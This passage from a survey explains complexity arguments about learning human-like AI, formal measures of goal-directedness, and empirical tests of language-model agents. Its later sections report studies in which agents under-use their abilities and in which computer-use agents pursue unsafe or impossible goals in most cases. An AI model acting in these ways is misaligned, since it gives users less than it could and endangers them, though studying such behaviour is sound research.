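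The proof is a reduction from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Its input is a source of random pairs (*x*, *y*), where *y* is a single bit, together with a promise that one of two cases holds. Either some short, efficient program always predicts *y* from *x*, or no short program predicts it noticeably better than a coin toss. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that deciding between these cases is NP-hard. Now suppose that a fast method solves AI-by-Learning. One could then

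1. give the method pairs from this source, treating each *x* as a situation and each *y* as a behaviour;
2. run the method many times and test every resulting program on new pairs;
3. answer "perfect" if the best program clearly beats chance, and "chance" otherwise.

The method should sometimes find a program that beats chance if a perfect program exists, but it cannot find one if no perfect program exists. The procedure would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, so AI-by-Learning must be intractable, assuming that NP-hard problems have no fast randomised algorithm.

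*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies the gap in this argument. The informal problem concerns the distribution of human behaviour, but the proof requires a method that works for every distribution a program can sample efficiently. The proof shows that any fast learning method fails on at least one of these distributions, but not that it fails on the distribution of human behaviour. Similarly, a particular 3-SAT formula may be easy to solve even though 3-SAT is NP-complete.

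Guerzhoy supports the objection by applying the proof to a trivial task. The situations become images, and the behaviours become labels for whether an image's average brightness is above 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. The rest of the proof stays the same, so it would show that learning to recognise bright images is intractable, which is plainly false.

Van Rooij and colleagues argue that real engineers have a harder task than Dr. Ingenia, because their data are noisy and incomplete. But the theorem does not establish a lower bound on the real difficulty, because it requires success on every distribution, which makes the problem much harder. Human behaviour has a lot of structure that a learning method can exploit. For example, chess moves follow the rules of chess, and networks designed for images learn images far more easily than arbitrary data. Children also learn much of human behaviour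 from a limited sample of it, presumably because they are born with suitable biases.

The proof might be repaired by finding human behaviour that is hard to learn. For example, people can carry out algorithms with pen and paper, including some whose output looks random to anyone who sees only the input and the result. Guerzhoy replies that learning may become easy if the data include the intermediate steps, and that leaving them out makes the problem artificial. He does not claim to have proved that human-like AI is tractable, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved human-like AI is inevitable.

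Existing systems already pass the test in the formal problem, at least for short conversations. There are about 4 × 10²⁸ strings of 20 letters and spaces. Even if a billion of them were sensible replies to a greeting, a random string would be one of them with probability below 10⁻¹⁹, while a language model gives a sensible reply almost every time. Yet van Rooij and colleagues state that current systems fail to meet even this low standard. The theorem concerns how the required computation grows as situations become more complex, which gives no reason to expect failure at the sizes that AI systems will meet in the next few decades.

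They also extend their conclusion to separate abilities such as reasoning and problem-solving. AI systems now do both at a level that few people reach. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* covers an OpenAI model's September 2026 proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down, which settled one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* includes a disproof of Connes's long-standing rigidity conjecture about infinite groups. For his analysis of the 3-SAT algorithm, Majdoddin directed Claude models that searched the literature, developed the proofs and wrote the text.

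These results show that an AI system can reach or exceed human performance in a demanding field without matching the full distribution of human behaviour. They do not show that AI systems have human-like minds, because proving a theorem is not the same as behaving like a human. Whether such systems are good models of the mind is an empirical question. *The New Associationism* (2026) argues that they may be useful models of human learning. It grants that they train on far more data than any person encounters, use learning algorithms with no known biological counterpart and fail in ways that people do not.

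## Describing AI systems as goal-directed agents

Every AI system runs a program, so in principle one could predict its behaviour from its code and the state of its machine. For a language model with billions of weights, this would take as much work as running the model. People instead predict what AI systems will do from their goals, as when a chess player expects a program to protect its queen. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether describing a system as having goals is true or merely useful, and computer scientists have recently devised formal tests to address the question.

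### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a system will do. From the physical stance, one applies the laws of physics to the system's parts. From the design stance, one assumes that the system works as its designer intended. From the intentional stance, one treats the system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires and predicts that it will do whatever serves those desires. Dennett held that attributing beliefs and goals to a system is justified when doing so helps predict its behaviour.

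*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws directly predict the parabola that a falling stone follows, which "it wants to reach the ground" does not explain. For a program that plays the board game Go, the mechanical description is a huge list of weights, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot. A thermostat lies in between, because the mechanical description ("start heating when the temperature is below the setting") and the goal-based one ("keep the temperature close to the setting") are about equally simple.

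### Comparing an agent with a device

Orseau and colleagues turned this comparison into a calculation. A device hypothesis states directly which output follows each input. An agent hypothesis states a utility function, and one derives the outputs by working out which actions would maximise it. Each hypothesis has a prior weight, which can be lower for longer descriptions, as in AIXI's prior. Let *M*_d be the weighted average probability that the device hypotheses assign to the observed outputs, and *M*_g the same for the agent hypotheses. If agents and devices start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

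Pr(agent | history) = *M*_g / (*M*_g + *M*_d).

Suppose a thermostat reads "cold" or "warm" at each step and turns a heater on or off. The room becomes comfortable only if the heater is on after a "cold" reading and off after a "warm" one. There are four possible devices: on when cold, on when warm, always on and always off. An observer considers two possible goals, a comfortable room and an uncomfortable one. The observer gives the two goals equal weight, does the same for the four devices, and assumes that neither agents nor devices make mistakes.

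The thermostat heats when the room is cold and stops when it is warm. After both readings, only one of the four devices and one of the two agents fit its behaviour, so the probability that it is an agent is (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3. More data will not change this figure, because the two remaining hypotheses predict the same actions. If the observer also considers the goals of making the room as hot or as cold as possible, only one agent in four fits and the probability falls to 1/2, which makes the thermostat a borderline case, as Dennett thought.

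The comparison is more informative for complex behaviour. Orseau and colleagues tested it on an object moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device could respond to its last move and to what was in front of it, which allows about 10¹⁴ different deterministic devices. An agent could have only four goals, one for each balloon. They found that a goal explains some paths better and a device explains others better. They also allowed for agents that occasionally switch goals, as many people do.

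### Whether the system would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) points out two problems with this approach. When a system has only a few possible behaviours, a goal cannot make its description much shorter. The calculation also considers only what the system actually does. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water perfectly, but it would not change if the pipe were wider. The paper therefore defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently.

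In an example from Kenton and colleagues, a mouse stands between two squares, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The floor is icy, so the mouse slips in the wrong direction a quarter of the time. Heading right gets it the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If experimenters start putting the cheese mostly on the left, a mouse that wants cheese will start heading left once it has learned of the change. Their algorithm uses the results of such experiments to identify which variables are decisions and which are the objectives those decisions serve.

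For the thermostat, the experiment is to replace the heater with a cooler. An ordinary thermostat would still switch the cooler on when the room is cold, so it is not an agent under this definition. But if its designers had known about the cooler, they would have built the thermostat differently, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Kenton and colleagues draw the same distinction for reinforcement learning, where the training process is an agent but a policy that no longer changes after training generally is not.

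Agents built on language models are harder to classify. Their weights are usually fixed while they work, but if a user tells such an agent that a command now deletes files instead of copying them, it can change its plan immediately. So it can adapt without retraining, at least to changes it can learn about from text. Kenton and colleagues note that it is also easy to tell people about changes.

### Measuring goal-directedness

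MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replaced the yes-or-no question with a measure of how well a candidate utility function *U* predicts a system's behaviour. They assume that a system pursuing *U* may make mistakes. For a single decision, it takes action *a* in situation *s* with probability

*p*_β(*a* | *s*) = exp(β E[*U* | *a*, *s*]) / *Z*,

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the formula for an agent that pays for information and starts from an even prior. A higher β means fewer mistakes. With *k* available actions, the system's goal-directedness is

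max over β of the average of [ln *p*_β(*a* | *s*) − ln(1/*k*)],

where the average is over what the system actually does. The result is zero if the utility function predicts no better than random guessing, and at most ln *k*.

If the thermostat always acts correctly, we can predict its action from the comfort goal with near certainty, and the measure is 0 − ln(1/2) ≈ 0.69. If it acts correctly 80 per cent of the time, the best prediction gives the correct action a probability of 0.8. The average logarithm is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50, so the measure is 0.19. MacDermott and colleagues get the same two figures for a mouse choosing whether to go towards cheese. A thermostat wired backwards also scores 0.69, because β can be negative and its mistakes are perfectly predictable. If someone disconnects the heater, the score is zero, because the thermostat can no longer affect the room.

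The three approaches can give different results. The table compares an ordinary thermostat, one stuck on, and one that observes the effects of its actions and reverses its rule if the heater becomes a cooler. The probabilities assume the two goals above and a room that is cold half the time.

| Thermostat | Probability that it is an agent | Would it adapt by itself? | Goal-directedness towards comfort |
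|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2/3 | No | 0.69 |
| Stuck on | 0 | No | 0 |
| Learns from results | 2/3 | Yes | 0.69 |

The ordinary thermostat and the one that learns behave identically as long as the heater works normally. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to change the effects of their actions.

MacDermott and colleagues also measured the goal-directedness of policies in a small grid world where the agent has to reach a goal square without falling off a cliff. Optimal policies scored lower when the goal area was larger, because more policies then succeed by accident. But the score stayed high when the program could search for the utility function that best predicted the behaviour. The policies headed for the nearest squares in the goal area, so a narrower goal predicted their behaviour better than the one the designers had set.

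### Dependence on the observer

All these results depend on the observer's choices. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that this is unavoidable, because deciding whether a system is an agent requires choosing where its boundary lies, which variables can count as causes, which goals are meaningful and which changes count as adaptation. The thermostat's boundary could include only its control box, or the heater as well. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees can be described as having the goal of doing so.

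Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. A mouse that runs towards cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or any food, and it might want it now or later. Each added condition defines a different goal, and one experiment cannot distinguish them all. They also doubt that looking inside the system would help. They trained up to 1,000 neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This shows that different weights can serve the same goal, but the networks were small and linear, and the experiment did not examine what happens inside a network while it runs.

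Some of their other examples are less convincing. In one, a grid contains no cheese, so wandering at random is as good a way to get cheese as any other, and they argue that a behavioural definition would count every mouse there as seeking cheese. But the measure from MacDermott and colleagues sensibly gives each of these mice a score of zero, meaning that its behaviour provides no evidence of cheese-seeking. A better example has two mice whose best moves depend on each other. A measure designed for one agent in a fixed environment does not cover this case, and extending it would involve the difficulty of computing equilibria.

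*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that the frame-dependent view would make agency a property of the observer's perspective instead of the system. But a measure can state the choices it depends on. A train passenger's speed is zero relative to the train and 200 kilometres an hour relative to the ground, and neither figure is a matter of opinion. Similarly, observers who agree on the decisions, the outcomes and the possible utility functions will all calculate the same goal-directedness for the thermostat. The claim that the thermostat is goal-directed is incomplete until it specifies the goal and the setting, as in "its goal-directedness towards comfort in this room is 0.69".

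The observer still has to choose sensible variables for the utility function. If utility can depend on a system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, so the triviality objection returns. MacDermott and colleagues therefore warn that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces would reveal little. A system strongly directed at a goal that nobody thought to measure can also get a low score.

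### Inferring goals from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour. Its basic difficulty is that a reward of zero in every state fits any behaviour, because it makes all policies optimal. Excluding that reward still leaves different goals that fit the same behaviour. A thermostat's actions fit the goal of keeping the room comfortable, but also the goal of keeping its sensor reading in the comfortable range. These goals require different actions only if something makes the reading differ from the room's temperature, such as a candle next to the sensor.

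Intermediate goals cause a similar ambiguity. MacDermott and colleagues proved that if an agent can affect next week's state of the world only through tomorrow's state, it scores at least as high for goal-directedness towards tomorrow's state as towards next week's. This makes long-term goals easier to detect early, but it also prevents the measure from showing which goal is the final one.

An observer who can design environments and watch an agent act in them can, in principle, identify its goal, according to a 2016 result cited in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The result assumes that the agent sees everything, maximises its utility perfectly and generalises perfectly to new environments. Arghal, Chen and colleagues consider these assumptions unlikely to hold for language models. Without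 such assumptions, an unusual goal can look the same as a false belief or a lack of ability. For example, a thermostat that leaves the heater off in a cold room may have the goal of keeping the room cold, or its sensor may be broken.

The computation needed to find rewards that make an agent's policy optimal depends on how the problem is described. If the observer has a list of all the states, their transition probabilities and the agent's whole policy, these rewards are the solutions to a set of linear inequalities. A linear program can find one in polynomial time, with a further condition to exclude the zero reward.

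Even testing one candidate goal can be intractable when the environment is described succinctly. Suppose a utility function assigns 1 to reaching a goal, ½ to giving up immediately, and 0 to trying and failing. An agent's choice to give up immediately fits this utility function exactly when no plan reaches the goal. Checking the fit therefore requires deciding whether a plan exists, which is PSPACE-complete for problems described in the STRIPS language.

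Inferring a system's goal gets harder as the number of candidate goals grows. Orseau and colleagues call this inference inherently harder than finding good behaviour for a known goal. Their program had to solve an MDP for each of the four balloons, but if the goal could be any subset of thirty facts, there would be more than a billion candidates. The measure from MacDermott and colleagues is easier to compute for one known utility function, because prediction quality has a single peak as β varies. If the candidates are all the functions that a neural network can represent, the search may stop at a function that is not the best, so it yields only a lower bound on the measure. MacDermott and colleagues expect exact computation to be intractable in large environments.

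### General agents contain world models

A planner works out behaviour from a goal and a model of the environment. In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer works out the goal from the behaviour and the model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) showed in *General agents contain world models* that, if an agent is general enough, an observer can also recover the model from the agent's behaviour and goals. Foster observes that designers of language-model agents need not supply a model of how actions change the world, so the theorem is relevant to whether such agents must learn one.

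The theorem assumes that

- the environment is an MDP without rewards, with finitely many states, at least two actions and transition probabilities that never change;
- the agent sees the current state, and it is possible to get from any state to any other;
- the agent follows a deterministic policy that takes a goal as input, where a goal is a sequence of up to *n* sub-goals or a choice between such sequences;
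- for every such goal, the agent succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ times the highest possible.

For *n* > 1, one can then calculate an estimate of every transition probability P from the agent's policy alone, with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

If P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 for *n* = 101 and 0.007 for *n* = 10,001. Even an agent with a high failure rate must have learned an accurate model if it meets the condition for long enough sequences. For rare events, the bound is much weaker relative to their probability. At *n* = 101 and P = 0.001, the error can be nearly 0.005, or nearly five times P.

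We extract the model by giving the agent either-or goals and observing which alternative it attempts. For example, suppose we want to know how often a push opens the courier's sticky door. We ask the courier to push the door 100 times and to commit, with its first action, to one of two outcomes: the door opens at most *k* times, or it opens more than *k* times. If the true probability is 0.48, an optimal courier chooses "more than *k*" for every *k* up to 47 and "at most *k*" from 48 onwards. We can infer the probability from the value of *k* at which it switches. A less reliable courier may switch too early or too late, which is why the error grows with δ.

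Agents that need to look only one step ahead are an exception. Richens and colleagues proved that if an agent's goals all concern the very next state, its policy gives no useful bound on any transition probability. Such an agent may need to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. The thermostat, with its one simple goal, does not need a world model either.

In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues trained agents that completely failed at some goals, which violated the last assumption. A simplified version of the method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to achieve longer sequences of goals.

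Savage's theorem derives probabilities that make an agent's choices look rational but need not match the world, whereas the probabilities in this theorem approximate the real ones. The theorem shows only that the policy contains this information, not that the agent uses it to plan or believes it in any deeper sense. The theorem does not cover environments where part of the state is hidden, as it is in most real environments. It also does not show that any particular language model performs well enough on enough goals to satisfy the assumptions.

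### Do language models choose like expected-utility maximisers?

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), the economists Buchanan and Foster tested twelve models in July 2026 on choices between investments. One option might have an expected return of 5 per cent and a standard deviation of 10 per cent, while another might have an expected return of 12 per cent and a standard deviation of 20 per cent. The model had to answer with a single token, such as "A" or "B". A language model gives every possible token a score, called a logit, and chooses a token with probability proportional to exp(logit/τ), where τ is a setting called temperature. Buchanan and Foster treated the logits as utilities. For models whose logits are hidden, they estimated the logits from repeated choices.

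The models ranked the investments with perfect or nearly perfect transitivity. They rejected investments that were clearly worse, and all twelve models were risk-averse, though to different degrees. Moving an option to another position could change the value a model assigned to it, and adding a third investment that was worse than one of the original two could change how strongly a model preferred one of those two to the other.

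Such shifts often leave the favourite unchanged. At a temperature of 1, reducing the difference between two logits from 2 to 1 lowers the probability of choosing the favourite from 88 to 73 per cent. But if the difference moves from 0.5 to −0.5, the favourite changes. The results therefore support using a utility function to summarise a model's choices when the options are presented in one way. They cast doubt on the stronger assumption that each option has a fixed value regardless of the other options. They do not directly test the independence axiom of von Neumann and Morgenstern, which concerns mixtures of lotteries rather than added options. The models answered immediately, so the results may differ when they reason first.

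*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recommends treating such tests as diagnostics of a trained system, not as evidence that it has a stable utility function. Zhou and Ackerman's *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (June 2026) provides a reason for this caution. Zhou and Ackerman asked seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving the lives of people from different countries, and fitted a utility function to each model's answers. These functions correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of choices that had not been used to fit them.

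Zhou and Ackerman then had the models write essays, grant abstracts and incident reports, and translate from Chinese. The prompt promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the work won a competition. Three other language models judged pairs of texts without seeing the promises. The table shows how often they preferred the text written under the first condition, leaving out ties:

| First condition | Second condition | Preference for the first |
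|---|---|---|
| An outcome the model ranks high | An outcome the model ranks low | 51.2% |
| An explicit appeal for effort | No appeal | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer or translator | "You are a skilled" one | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome | No outcome mentioned | 40.5% |

The first figure is indistinguishable from chance, although the appeals for effort show that the models could do better work. If one utility function governed everything a model does, and the model expected better work to raise the chance of an outcome it valued, it should have worked harder for that outcome. The models may not have believed in the sponsor. However, the harmful outcomes lowered the quality of their work, so the promises had some effect. The experiment supports the narrow reading of the representation theorems, on which a utility function summarises a set of choices and need not explain what the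 agent does elsewhere.

### Do they use their full abilities?

A poor result can mean that an agent lacks ability or that it does not fully use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separated these explanations by testing eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. They define goal-directedness as

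(*R* − *R*₀) / (*R** − *R*₀),

where *R* is the agent's average result, *R*₀ is the result of acting at random, and *R** is the result the agent would get by fully using its abilities. If random towers average 15 centimetres, the agent could manage 18 and it builds one of 17, its goal-directedness is 2/3. An agent with little ability can still score 1.

To estimate *R**, they tested the model on each part of a task separately, then simulated an agent that did every part of the full task as well as the model had done it in isolation. In one task, the model had to measure three to five blocks and build the tallest possible tower from two of them. In another, it had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, which is a version of the NP-complete partition problem but is easy with so few blocks. Each measurement had a random error of about 10 per cent of the block's height.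 The model could reduce this error by measuring again, and averaging four measurements halves the typical error.

Most models did not fully use their abilities, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but went ahead without them. One of its readings was 11.32 centimetres, although no block was taller than 10. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. When Everitt and colleagues urged Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it", its results improved but stayed well below what it could achieve.

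These models fall short even of a standard that allows for their limited abilities, as bounded optimality allows for a machine's limits. But Everitt and colleagues measured only how well the models pursued the goal in the prompt. Developers may also have trained the models to finish quickly or keep their answers short, and for an agent with those goals, skipping measurements could be rational. All eight models are now old, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones.

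### Larger problems and distractions

Arghal and colleagues tested how well GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, navigates square grids of different sizes and wall densities. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15, and from no walls to a full maze. They showed the model the whole grid, and it chose one move at a time. For each combination of size and wall density, they ran it ten times on each of ten grids and compared its moves with the shortest paths. The share of optimal moves fell steadily as grids became larger and had more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference.

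Computational complexity does not explain the decline. A 15 × 15 grid has only 225 squares, and a simple search finds the shortest path almost instantly. The proof that planning is PSPACE-complete applies to problems described succinctly, not to maps that show every state. The results, published in 2026, therefore count against describing this model as a planner that reliably carries out such a search, but they do not establish a limit on what stronger models can do.

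The model handled intermediate goals well. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When the door was removed, making the key useless, it still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. A pure planner would ignore a useless key, so this behaviour looks more like a learned habit of collecting keys, though the model still reached the goal in 98.9 per cent of those runs.

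Arghal and colleagues also trained probes, small programs designed to read information from a network's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of where the agent and the goal were, as well as plans several moves long. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. This partly answers Rajcic and Søgaard's doubts about looking inside a system, although a map and a plan are easier to define than a goal. Arghal and colleagues also found that language models, including leading ones at the time, did poorly when they could see only part of the grid and often retraced their steps needlessly. An agent that kept an accurate belief state, as the POMDP model requires, would needlessly retrace its steps less often.

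### Persistence and stated goals

Agents can also pursue a goal too persistently. *Just Do It!?* (2025) tested agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and choosing actions. It gave them goals that were unsafe, unreliable or impossible. On average, the models showed an intention to pursue the goal anyway in 80.8 per cent of cases. Small models often failed to carry out that intention. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, showed the intention in 84.4 per cent of cases but completed the undesired action in only 21.1 per cent.

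This resembles what Rao and Georgeff call blind commitment, whereas a single-minded agent would stop once it no longer believed success was possible. The match is imperfect because some of the models may not have detected the obstacle, and even a single-minded agent can pursue a goal that is achievable but unsafe.

In logics of intention, an agent's goal shapes its plans, and language models often write their plans down. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents* (2026) examined 946 plans that models wrote while playing the board game Risk. In results from May 2026, Gemini explicitly mentioned the final objective in 58.5 per cent of its plans, compared with 3.1 per cent for Claude, 1.4 per cent for Kimi and 0.4 per cent for GPT-5.1. Gemini mentioned the objective more often as it came closer to winning, and did so in every plan once it held at least 20 territories.

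Turns in which a model mentioned its goal gained an average of 5.2 territories, compared with 4.1 for other turns. But most of the turns that mentioned a goal came from Gemini, often when it was already ahead, so the difference does not show that stating the goal improved its play. On these figures, Gemini best fits the description of an agent with persistent goals. However, a model can pursue a goal without mentioning it, so the figures are weak evidence that the other models lacked such goals.

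### Matching effort to difficulty

An agent that reasons well about its own reasoning should spend little effort on easy tasks. Yin and Feng (2026), in *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?*, give the example of an agent asked to replace one icon on a website with another that is already in the project. It may spend minutes rereading files and checking dependencies before changing two lines. They measure the waste as

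(actual cost − minimum cost) / minimum cost,

where cost combines time, tokens, tool calls and files read. An agent that spends five times the necessary amount scores 4.

They propose that an agent first estimate which files and steps a task needs, try the smallest plan that might work, and look further only if a check fails. This resembles satisficing, with the check as the aspiration level. In tests on 121 simulated programming edits, reported in July 2026, their method and the strongest alternative both succeeded every time, but theirs cost 85 per cent less and read 92 per cent fewer files. It cost only 16 per cent less than a more adaptive method that already chose which files to retrieve.

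The simulation compares strategies under assumed costs and does not measure how any deployed agent behaves. Yin and Feng also tested GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on edits to a real software library and checked the results with the library's own tests. The model still read more than it needed to, but by less than in the simulation. These findings support the metareasoning view that stopping early can be rational, but they weaken the claim that these agents already allocate their computation well. The method depends on reliable checks. If a quick test passes even though the edit has broken something elsewhere, the agent stops too soon.
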